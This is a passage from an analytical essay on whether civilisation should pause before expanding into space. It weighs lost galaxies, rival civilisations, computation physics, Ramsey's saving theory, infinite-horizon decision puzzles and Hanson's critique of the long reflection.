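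A ship or signal heading for a distant galaxy has to cross the original gap plus the space that appears along the way. If it leaves too late, new space appears ahead of it faster than it can travel, and it never arrives. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving the Earth today can eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond that distance, and we see them by light that left them long ago.

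Each year the boundary of the reachable universe moves inwards by about one light year, and about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach. That is thousands of stars every second, but only one part in five billion of what we could reach is lost each year. The table shows how much the chance of survival would have to rise from 80% to make up for various delays, if the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies within reach.

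| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of survival that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 80.000016% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 80.00016% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 80.016% |
| 50 million years | 1% | 80.8% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% | 100% |

On these figures, one percentage point of survival is worth a delay of at least 50 million years, five times Bostrom's estimate.

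Ord's formula for delay counts the time that civilisation spends at a low level. Losing galaxies instead lowers the level of everything that comes later. If the future lasts a million years, the lost time matters far more than the lost galaxies. The two losses are about equal if it lasts five billion years, and in a longer future the galaxies matter more. A civilisation that settled other galaxies would probably last longer than five billion years, since even at the speed of light it would need 30 billion years to reach half of them.

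The percentages are nearly the same for any ship travelling at 2% of the speed of light or more, but the number of galaxies within reach depends heavily on speed. A ship at half the speed of light can reach only an eighth as many as light can. Raising its speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would put 6% more galaxies within reach, enough to make up for nearly 300 million years of delay. People would therefore lose much more by launching slow ships too early than by waiting for slightly faster ones, provided they kept working on ships during the pause.

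### Starlight

Stars also burn fuel while people wait. The Sun has roughly five billion years of fuel left, so it burns about one part in five billion of that fuel each year, the same as the share of galaxies lost each year. If every star were like the Sun and starlight were the only usable energy, a pause would lose about twice as much as the table shows.

But starlight is only a small part of the energy a star contains. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its whole life. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off about 5.7% of its mass as light, roughly eighty times as much. For a civilisation that could use black holes as power stations, the wasted starlight would be a small loss. We don't know whether anyone could build such power stations, or how much of the universe's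 matter is usable at all. Ord points out that 98% of it is either dark matter, which we don't know how to use, or very thin gas between galaxies.

### How quickly expansion could begin

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that civilisation would not need millions of years to start settling space after a long pause. If it did, the pause would do more damage. They imagine sending out small machines that land on an asteroid, copy themselves using material they find there, and then build whatever else the settlers need. Their model machine weighs 30 grams. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes carrying these machines, so each probe would need only enough fuel to slow down. A probe using nuclear fission could travel at half the speed of light and would weigh 35 tonnes at launch, while one using antimatter could travel at 99% of the speed of light and would weigh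 only 5 kilograms.

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. Humanity would take more than 20 billion years to use that much energy at its present rate, but a civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could gather it in those six hours. The paper's design assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. Its assumed weight for a self-copying machine is also optimistic, since an earlier design came to 500 tonnes.

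If this is even roughly right, a civilisation could spend its whole pause on other things and still start quickly at the end. It would also have to guard its launchers carefully, because anyone who controlled them for a day could end the pause for everybody.

### Rival civilisations

Other civilisations could use the same methods. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a civilisation in any of millions of other galaxies could have reached ours by now, but we see no sign of one.

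Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate when we might meet an alien civilisation. They start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. Suppose a planet must pass through n very unlikely steps, such as the origin of complex life, before it can produce a civilisation. The chance that it has completed them all by time t is then proportional to t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after ours.

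Their explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before then. They infer how often expanding civilisations arise by assuming that we appeared at a typical time. They also infer that these civilisations expand at more than about a third of the speed of light, because if they were slower, we would probably see their territory covering large parts of the sky. On these assumptions, expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

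A civilisation can't safely plan to wait until it sees a rival coming. If a rival started a billion light years away and expanded at half the speed of light, people would have a billion years between first seeing it and meeting it. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have about ten million years. Ord adds that a rival could stay hidden by delaying any activity visible from far away.

Suppose that rivals expanding as fast as us would meet us on every side in 200 million years. If we delayed for a million years, they would take about 0.75% of the space we could have had. If the meeting were 2 billion years away, we would lose about 0.075%. These losses are roughly 4 to 40 times as large as the loss from cosmic expansion. They are probably too high, because Hanson and colleagues estimate the date of the first meeting, and rivals in other directions would be further away. Even at the higher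 rate, a ten-thousand-year pause would lose us less than one part in 10,000 of the space.

The dates are very uncertain. If planets around small stars can't support advanced life, and there were only one or two unlikely steps, humans may not be early at all. The model also assumes we would notice the changes that expanding civilisations make. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without doing anything visible on the scale of a galaxy. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility and accept that an empty-looking sky would then be no evidence of how fast others expand.

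How bad it is to lose space to a rival also depends on what the rival does with it. If other civilisations would create as much value per galaxy as we would, moving the border between us doesn't change the total value. The loss is largest if they would do something worthless or terrible.

### Whether waiting makes computation cheaper

Waiting reduces the resources a civilisation could have, but Sandberg and colleagues argue that it could also increase what the civilisation can do with them by an enormous factor. Their argument is about computation, which matters here because future minds may run on computers.

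A computer has to erase information in order to correct errors and reuse its memory. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. In deep space, which faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, it is about a hundredth of that.

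As space expands, this radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees, and the same amount of energy will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does today. Converting the Earth's mass into energy at that point would power more computing than converting the entire observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced aliens may be waiting for the cold, which would explain why we don't see them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that aestivate, or sleep through hot summers.

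The full multiplier is probably unattainable. Near the lowest temperature, even a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10^17 years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues think a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero is a more realistic target. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and a given amount of energy would then be enough to erase nearly 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

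Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, from the computer to somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is cold. But the universe still contains many other things that can absorb disorder, such as bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between two such bodies can power the erasure and push the disorder into the colder one. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

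A civilisation can compute today, store the resulting disorder in matter it controls, and release it into space once space is cold. Similarly, a household whose local dump charges less every year can keep its rubbish in its own bins until the price falls, so it has no reason to stop cooking in the meantime. Delaying computation helps only when the civilisation's storage is full, after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference in temperature.

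The reply seems to succeed, at least for the idealised machines that both sides discuss, and it removes most of the supposed benefit of waiting. It also adds a reason to gather matter early, because even matter that is useless for anything else can serve as a bin. The two papers disagree about when to use resources, but both imply that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should first expand and take control of them.

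### Whether thinking could go on for ever

Any pause would be a negligible part of a future with no end. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to think forever with a limited supply of energy. He supposed that a creature could live at lower and lower temperatures. It would think at a speed proportional to its temperature but use energy at a rate proportional to the square of its temperature, so each thought would take less energy than the one before. It would also have to hibernate for longer and longer periods to get rid of its heat.

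Suppose a creature's temperature falls over time in proportion to t^−0.4, and the share of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. It then thinks at an average rate proportional to t^−0.8 and uses energy at an average rate proportional to t^−1.2. Added up over all time, these rates allow infinitely many thoughts for a finite amount of energy.

In 2000, Krauss and Starkman objected in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the scheme can't work if dark energy stays constant. Space then has a minimum temperature, which also limits aestivation. Each thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. Krauss and Starkman also doubt that the scheme would work in other expanding universes, partly because the sleeper needs an alarm clock and any alarm clock will eventually fail. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered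 that his main argument survives if life resembles an analog computer rather than a digital one, but the scheme still fails if the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman calculate that there is enough energy for creatures with metabolisms like ours to last more than 10^50 years, although matter may decay first. Even a million-year pause would use almost none of the time available. The harm from pausing is that galaxies move out of reach and rivals arrive in the meantime.

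### If dark energy is changing

These figures assume that the density of dark energy never changes. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. Combined with other data, their measurements differed from the predictions for constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova observations they included. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery.

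According to Ord, the effect of a change in dark energy depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is exactly −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the case for patience stays much the same.

If dark energy weakened so much that w stayed above −1/3, expansion would stop accelerating and people could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Waiting would then put no galaxy permanently out of reach, and Dyson's scheme might have a chance of working, despite the alarm clock problem. Resources might still be finite in practice, because most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached the furthest galaxies, and other civilisations would probably have claimed many of them.

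A value of w that stayed below −1 would be much worse, because expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, in what cosmologists call the Big Rip. Civilisation would then have a deadline and less reason to be patient, though Sandberg and colleagues expect that deadline to be far off for any plausible value of w. None of these possibilities makes ten thousand years a large part of the time remaining, so the choice about a pause of that length can be made before cosmologists agree on which is correct.

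### Calendar time and subjective time

The number of galaxies civilisation loses by waiting depends on how much calendar time passes, regardless of how much anyone thinks during it. If minds running on computers could think a million times as fast as we do, they could fit a million years of deliberation into one calendar year, and civilisation would lose about three galaxies instead of three million. These minds could also slow down or switch themselves off, so that a billion-year wait would feel like an instant.

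Thinking faster would make communication and physical experiments seem slower. A radio signal takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to someone thinking a million times as fast as we do. Discussion across the planet would be like exchanging letters, and a reply from across the solar system could seem to take centuries. Experiments that depend on the growth of a tree or a child would still take as long as they do now. A long deliberation could therefore fit into a short pause only if people could do most of it by thinking or by testing ideas in simulations.

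The risk of a pause also depends on both calendar time and experienced time. Faster thinking doesn't change the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth in a given year, but quarrels, plots and changes in values probably depend on how much people think and do. Suppose the chance that a pause goes wrong is one in a million for each year of experience. Ten thousand years of deliberation would then carry a risk of about 1%, even if it took only ten calendar years. Fast thinking nearly eliminates the already tiny loss of galaxies, but it may do little to reduce the larger risk that the pause goes wrong.

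### Claiming resources without using them

A civilisation could also stop the loss by sending machines to claim distant galaxies and leave them untouched until people decided what to do with them. Sandberg and colleagues expect a waiting civilisation to do something like this. Its machines would watch over its territory, keep out invaders, and stop younger civilisations from launching their own probes.

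In principle, a civilisation could send the machines to secure the galaxies first and decide on their final instructions later. Light can reach further than any ship, so a message sent after the pause could still reach every galaxy that the machines could. Even if the machines travelled at 99% of the speed of light, people could wait more than 100 million years before sending the message.

The machines would have to obey a message that might not arrive for billions of years, and nobody could catch them if they had a fault. Someone would also have to decide beforehand who had the right to send the message, and whether the machines should use force against any aliens they met. These are some of the decisions the pause was supposed to postpone.

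Sending machines to claim galaxies before a ten-thousand-year pause would save about one part in 500,000 of the future from cosmic expansion, and perhaps as much as one part in 13,000 if rivals are close. It would be worthwhile only if the chance that it ruined the future was smaller than the fraction saved. Nobody could be that confident in machines that had to work unsupervised for billions of years, so for a pause of this length it seems better to wait and accept the loss.

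## Planning well when no last date is in view

Civilisation's physical limits are so distant that nobody planning today could name its last year, so economists and decision theorists often simplify by assuming there isn't one. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, showed why even a perfectly patient planner with endless time should not sacrifice all present enjoyment to reach a better state sooner, even though any sacrifice looks tiny beside an eternity of benefits.

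### How much a patient society should give up

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much of its income a nation that lasts for ever should save. Whatever people don't consume becomes capital, which raises later income. He gave later welfare full weight because he thought that discounting it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He also assumed that economic progress can raise enjoyment only up to a maximum, which he called Bliss. A nation might reach Bliss or only approach it.

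Enjoyment added up over endless time is infinite, so Ramsey added up the shortfalls from Bliss instead and looked for the plan with the smallest total. That plan follows a simple rule:

saving × marginal utility of consumption = B − present enjoyment.

The marginal utility of consumption is the extra enjoyment people get from consuming one more pound.

Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a short proof. Suppose a nation that saves z pounds a year saves one pound less. Somebody enjoys the extra pound, but the nation takes 1/z of a year longer to save the same amount, which delays everything afterwards. It therefore has 1/z of a year less at Bliss and 1/z of a year more at its present level. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the enjoyment from the extra pound. Ord's formula for a delay with an exogenous end has the same form.

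Suppose enjoyment is B − 1/c, where B is Bliss and c is consumption. The shortfall from Bliss is then 1/c, which halves when consumption doubles, and the marginal utility is 1/c². The rule requires saving × 1/c² = 1/c, so saving equals consumption and the nation saves half its income.

If all income comes from capital with a fixed return, a nation that always saves a share s of its income has a total shortfall proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)). Saving 90% is therefore as bad as saving 10%, and both give a total shortfall 2.8 times as large as saving half. With a 5% return, the nation that saves 90% would consume more than the nation that saves half after about 80 years, and would do so forever. It still does worse overall, because both nations are much closer to Bliss by then, and the extra consumption adds less enjoyment than the early generations gave up.

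The right share of income to save depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If marginal utility is c^−α, the nation saves 1/α of its income, which is two-thirds when α is 1.5 and one-third when α is 3. If α is 1 or less, enjoyment has no upper limit and Ramsey's rule gives no answer. Impatience lowers the share. With α at 2 and a 5% return, a pure time preference rate of 0.5% reduces saving from 50% to 45% of income, and a rate of 3% reduces it to 20%. Ramsey found that if the rate exceeded the 5% return, the nation would use up its capital until its people could barely survive.

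These shares are high. In another illustration, Ramsey calculated that a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, far more than anyone would normally suggest. Under his rule, people living now would therefore give up a great deal, but they would still have something to live on.

Ramsey also considered a person with a limited time to live, who saves at first and spends the money later. Suppose this person has the same utility function, lives on capital with a 5% return and leaves nothing behind. With 40 years to live, they should at first save 21% of their income. With 100 years they should save about 46%, and with 1,000 years almost exactly half. However long they live, they start running down their capital about 28 years before the end. Someone with a very long but finite future should therefore save at first almost exactly as much as if it were endless.

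Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the possibility that wars and earthquakes might destroy what people had saved. He also assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume it. A society making sacrifices for its distant descendants would have to consider both risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* attributes the early neglect of Ramsey's paper to the Great Depression, when about a quarter of the workforce in Europe and the United States was unemployed. Ramsey had assumed full employment, and unemployment was a more urgent problem for economists.

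### Comparing futures that never end

Adding up shortfalls works only if the total is finite. A future worth 1 every year for ever and one worth 2 every year for ever both add up to infinity, although the second is clearly better. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965 to get round this problem, and David Gale refined it in 1967. Under this criterion, one future is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead.

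For example, suppose one civilisation settles immediately for 5 units of value a year. Another spends ten years thinking, during which it gets 1 unit a year, and then gets 6 a year. Both have accumulated 250 units after 50 years, and from then on the second is always ahead.

On this criterion, any finite delay is worthwhile if it raises the value of every later year by some fixed amount. It would favour a pause of ten thousand years with no value if every later year were 0.0001% better as a result. But a civilisation that paused would need about ten billion years to make up the loss, so if it lasted only a billion, it would have done better not to pause. A planner with a finite future has to consider when one plan overtakes another, as well as whether it ever does.

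Endless time can also make delay look far worse than it is. Suppose value rises by one unit every year forever. A one-year delay leaves every later year one unit lower, and the losses add up to infinity. If the same rise lasts a million years and then stops at a fixed date, the delay loses only about two millionths of the total value.

The overtaking criterion can't rank some pairs of futures. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) discusses the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on, which could describe a civilisation whose good and bad years keep getting more extreme. Its running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, so it is alternately ahead of and behind a future worth nothing in every year, and neither stays ahead. If the last year were known, the two could be ranked, because the alternating future is better if it stops in an odd year and worse if it stops in an even one.

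A cleverer criterion won't fully solve this. Suppose we want a ranking that puts one future above another if it is better in some years and worse in none, and that doesn't change when we swap a finite number of years. *Evaluating the Infinite* reports that mathematicians have proved any such ranking either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or depends on the axiom of choice. That axiom lets mathematicians assume that a complete ranking exists without being able to describe it.

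Strict neutrality about time also causes problems. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) compares the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, where both continue to alternate for ever. The overtaking criterion favours the sequence that begins with three good years. But each sequence is an infinite rearrangement of the other, so someone who thinks the order of years never matters should rank them equally.

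### Going out of the way to reach a good road

Economists have also studied the best plan for a long but finite horizon. Suppose the fish stock in a lake grows fastest, by 100 tonnes a year, when it is at 500 tonnes. A village starts with only 100 tonnes and wants the largest total catch. It should not fish until the stock reaches 500 tonnes, which might take five or six years, then catch 100 tonnes a year and empty the lake on the last day. The stock stays at 500 tonnes for about 89% of a 50-year plan and about 99% of a 500-year plan.

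In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared this kind of plan to driving on a turnpike, an American toll road. On a long journey, it is worth going out of your way to reach the fast road and staying on it until you are near your destination. Turnpike theorems show that, under suitable conditions, the best plan stays close to the best sustainable path in all but a limited number of years. However small a distance is chosen to count as "close", this limit doesn't grow with the horizon.

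The conditions are demanding. People must be able to get from their starting point to the best path, and from there to wherever they have to finish. Technology and preferences must stay the same or change predictably. Standard versions also need diminishing returns, so that a mixture of two plans does at least as well as the average of the two. If large efforts bring disproportionately large rewards, there may be several good paths, and the right one may depend on where people start. Discounting must be weak or absent, because strong impatience can move the best path or make it fluctuate forever.

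Where these conditions hold, they support making an early effort to reach an excellent state and then staying near it, rather than settling at the first tolerable one. A village that kept its stock at 200 tonnes, for example, would catch much less than it could. The first steps are much the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion.

But the villagers know how fish multiply, whereas civilisation doesn't know which way of living is the best it could sustain, so it might make great sacrifices to reach the wrong one. The villagers could also let the stock recover after a mistake, while people who had settled distant galaxies might be unable to reverse theirs.

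### When there is always something better to wait for

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that improves forever. His puzzle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), is when to drink the wine. Whatever day you choose, it would be better the next day. But if you keep waiting for that reason, you never drink it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a more painful version. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell first, and he accepts again. If he accepts every offer, he spends eternity in Hell and never gets the endless stay in Heaven he has earned. A nation that saved its whole income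 every year would make the same mistake, which Ramsey's nation avoids by enjoying half its income along the way.

A last date doesn't solve the wine problem by itself. The 2019 forum post *An optimal stopping paradox* points out that someone with a finite life would put off the reward until the end, and a longer life would only mean a longer wait. A downside to waiting can help, such as a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks the bottle. If the wine's quality equals its age in years, it is then best to drink it after about 100 years. But if its quality grows by 2% a year, waiting another year is always better, because the improvement more than makes up for the risk. The owner should stop waiting only when the yearly percentage improvement falls below the yearly risk.

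Unlike wine, which people drink once, a good society benefits people for as long as it lasts, so each year of waiting also uses up a year of the better future. How much this shortens the best pause depends on whether quality has a ceiling. If the quality of the eventual society rose in proportion to the length of the pause, without limit, the best pause would be half of the future. In the earlier model, in which reflection halves the remaining shortfall every century, the best pause is about 2,200 years in a billion-year future and only about 3,200 years in a trillion-year future. The pause grows so little because there is so little left to improve.

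### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues show that a series of sensible decisions can lead to disaster even when nobody has to wait. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden, which she wants above all to avoid. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1, whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and stays. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

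If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she should judge whole sets of pieces rather than each piece separately. Almost any finite set is better than the infinite one, but no set is best, because she could always improve a finite set by adding another piece.

If she decides about the pieces one at a time, it matters whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she could commit to taking a million pieces and then stopping. Otherwise, when she reaches piece 1,000,001, taking it will still look better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that it is rational for her to take every piece if her present choice doesn't affect her later ones. They blame the resulting disaster on her inability to bind herself rather than on any irrational choice. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, arguing that such disasters may count against the decision rule that leads to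 them. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses the phrase "discontinuity at infinity" for the underlying pattern, in which choices keep improving but their limit is far worse.

Successive generations are in a position somewhat like Eve's. Each can reasonably think that one more year of waiting, or of rapid growth, will make no difference. But they can also influence their successors through laws, institutions and education, so they are less helpless than Eve is when she cannot bind herself.

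That influence doesn't have to be perfect if the future is finite. With infinitely many pieces, Eve is practically certain to take infinitely many, even if her chance of breaking the plan at each piece is only one in ten million, independent of the others. With a million pieces, the chance that she breaks the plan even once is about 10%.

### Whether to settle for enough

Satisficing may not stop someone who judges one decision at a time from postponing for ever. The owner of the ever-better wine could decide that a quality of 100 is good enough and drink it after 100 years. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if drinking it then is good enough, so is postponing, since postponing leaves even better options open.

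The encyclopedia's solution is to judge whole strategies. Drinking the wine in year 100 is a good enough strategy, and never drinking it isn't. This makes it harder to say why a particular act is right or wrong, because that depends on a strategy and not only on the act's results. The solution is still useful as practical advice. People who begin a long pause should decide beforehand what would count as a reason to end it.

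Critics object that satisficing lets people choose something worse for no reason, as when a seller turns down the higher offer for Schmidtz's house. The objection seems right whenever a better option requires no extra sacrifice.

The objection that it is irrational to choose a worse option than you could have has much less force when no option is best. If a wine keeps improving forever, whoever drinks it could have chosen a better date, so choosing a worse option can't be irrational in itself unless it is irrational to drink the wine at all. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that we can still rank the options. If God offers you any finite lifespan and more life is always better, asking for two years is better than asking for one, even though no request is the right one.

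If value has a ceiling, a satisficer can set a standard that isn't arbitrary. Suppose the wine's quality after n years is 100 × (1 − 1/n). It reaches 90% of its upper limit after ten years and 99% after 100 years. MacAskill's 90% standard for a near-best future makes sense for the same reason. Any standard is partly arbitrary if value has no ceiling, because there is no upper limit from which to calculate a percentage.

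People can also act on the best plan they have found and replace it when they find a better one. They don't have to prove that no better plan exists. That would be hopeless, since even 300 yes-or-no facts about the world allow about 10^90 situations. They never turn down an improvement they could have without giving up anything more, so the critics' objection doesn't apply. This is a good reason to keep improving a decent society instead of waiting to find a perfect one, but the approach works only for choices that people can later change.

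### How long to go on exploring

A civilisation that doesn't know the best way to live has to divide its effort between exploring (trying new options) and exploiting (using the best one found so far). Suppose ordinary life is worth 1 unit per period. A trial takes up ten periods, which would otherwise have been worth 10 units, and has a 1% chance of finding a permanent 5% improvement.

If civilisation lasts 100 periods, 90 are left after the trial, so the expected gain is 1% × 5% × 90, or 0.045, far less than the 10 lost to the trial. If it lasts a million periods, the expected gain is about 500, and the trial is well worth making. The trial breaks even at about 20,000 periods. Over a million periods, even a 1% chance of a 0.1% improvement would just about make up for the same loss, so people with a long future should try many ideas that will probably fail.

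This calculation leaves out any value that exploring has in itself and assumes that everyone gives up ordinary life for the trial. If one community in a hundred makes the trial and everyone else can copy the result, the loss falls from 10 to 0.1, and the trial makes up for it after about 210 periods.

The result can change completely under other assumptions, even with a million periods ahead:

| Assumption | Expected gain | Expected cost |
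|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 500 | 10 |
| Only one community in 100 takes part | 500 | 0.1 |
| The world changes and the improvement lasts 1,000 periods | 0.5 | 10 |
| Civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending in each period | About 0.5 | About 10 |
| The trial has a 0.1% chance of destroying the whole future | About 500 | About 1,010 |

Suppose a trial means giving up ten years for a 1% chance of making the future 5% better. A one-in-2,000 chance of losing the whole future would cancel the entire benefit. A longer future doesn't change this, because it increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain. In a changing world, old answers stop being useful, so people need to keep repeating trials that use few resources. When civilisation is likely to end soon, few large trials have time to produce enough benefit to justify them. People who expect to survive only another 500 years should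 reduce the danger before starting the ten-year trial.

Exploration needn't take up much of a long future. Statisticians study a similar problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that, if the machines never change, a good strategy can keep the number of plays on worse machines roughly proportional to the logarithm of the total number of plays. Going from a thousand plays to a million only about doubles the number of plays on worse machines. The gambler keeps checking the other machines, but less and less often. A civilisation could explore its options in the same way, provided that trying one of them couldn't destroy it.

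### When the end exists but nobody knows the date

Advice from models of an endless future is safest to use when the advice from finite-horizon versions converges to it as the horizon gets longer. Ramsey's saving rate meets this condition, and so does the advice to spend most of the time near the best sustainable path. The claim that any lasting improvement justifies any delay does not, because the smaller the improvement, the longer the future must be for its benefits to outweigh the delay.

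Even if civilisation is certain to end, its expected lifespan can be infinite when the last date is unknown. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting more than about 160 years, but its expected lifespan is infinite because it would last so long if the risk were very low. A planner who maximised expected value would accept almost any delay for a small permanent improvement.

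Suppose the ten years of a pause are worth nothing in themselves but make every later year 1% better. The pause does more good than harm only if civilisation lasts a little over 1,000 years, and the chance of that is about 10%. The planner would approve the pause despite the 90% chance that it does more harm than good. If people first reduced the yearly risk of civilisation ending to one in a million, the same pause would have a 99.9% chance of doing more good than harm.

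## Whether a safe pause can last without fixing the future

The calculations about long pauses have mostly assumed that the people who start a pause can keep it going and end it when they choose. But the first group to settle space, or to build some much more powerful technology, might gain a lasting advantage over everyone who waited. To keep a pause going for ten thousand years, somebody must be able to stop every group that would rather not wait. Whoever has that power could also use it to fix the future, which the pause was meant to prevent.

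### Decisions that come before the pause

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that people would have to make some of the largest decisions before they could start reflecting. To remove the risk of nuclear war, they might need a world government or a single dominant power, but whether to have either is the kind of question they wanted time to consider. People might also wait more willingly if they expected to live to see the result, but whether to greatly extend human life is another such question.

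He also expects the pause to break down. If a rival can gain by breaking it, everyone will expect somebody to do so, and waiting will be pointless. Whether this happens depends on how much the rivals would lose by hurrying. Suppose two powers will share a future worth 100 equally if both wait. If either hurries, the future is worth only 60. A power that hurries alone gets 80% of that, and if both hurry they share it equally. A power that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, because it gets 50 by waiting and 48 by hurrying. But if the rival hurries, it gets 12 by waiting and 30 by hurrying. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hurry is below 10%. If hurrying reduced the value of the future to 40, it should wait as long as that chance was below 60%. Good evidence that hurrying does damage would make a pause easier to keep, and so would reliable ways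 of checking on rivals.

A reader raised a related worry in *AMA Toby Ord*, an online question session about *The Precipice*. Bostrom had discussed much stronger policing and global governance as a defence against dangerous technologies. The reader asked whether such measures might prevent the long reflection, either through permanent totalitarianism or through caution so extreme that nobody could think freely. The book partly answers this. Ord fears that a single point of control over the world could lock in bad values, and he guesses that humanity would be safer with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

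That would be enough to prevent a few reckless acts, but Hanson thinks a pause would have to prevent far more.

### Hanson's case against the long reflection

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argues that irreversible change is common. Many small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them would now be ruinously expensive. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to supervise ordinary life everywhere.

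Hanson also thinks the pause would change the people living through it. They would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so, and the pause might go on forever.

A world government would have no competitors either. Hanson doesn't discuss this, but Forethought points out that competition between countries has been an important source of change. Today, people living under a bad policy can see other countries doing better, and some can leave, but neither would be possible under a single government.

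Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about an especially important step. MacAskill's suggested rule against settling other star systems before 2100 seems to fit that description, but a million-year reflection clearly doesn't.

### Replies to Hanson

Some readers discussing the post in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought the real disagreement was about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by "ems", copies of human minds running on computers. One reader argued that Hanson doesn't much want to steer the future towards present human values, so he sees little point in a pause that would help people do so. Hanson replied that he values a great deal in the age of em, probably more than in today's world, and would prefer an age of em without restrictions to a reflection that never ended. But he also doubted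 that restrictions people chose after a long reflection would improve matters. This doubt is about how much people would learn, so someone who shared all his critics' values could still agree with him.

Another reader argued that the long reflection follows from taking *Astronomical Waste* seriously. If making existential catastrophe a few percentage points less likely is worth waiting millennia, and if a superintelligence launched with the values of 2025 might itself be such a catastrophe, then a wise society would be prepared to wait that long before launching a superintelligence. This is a good reason to want a pause, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's doubts about whether people could keep one going safely. The reader admitted that humanity may never be able to coordinate well enough.

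Several readers thought Hanson underestimated how easily people can live without change, since technology hardly changed for most of human history. That history is some evidence that people could tolerate a static world, but weaker evidence that anyone could maintain one, because Stone Age societies didn't have to stop their members from using powerful technologies they already knew how to build.

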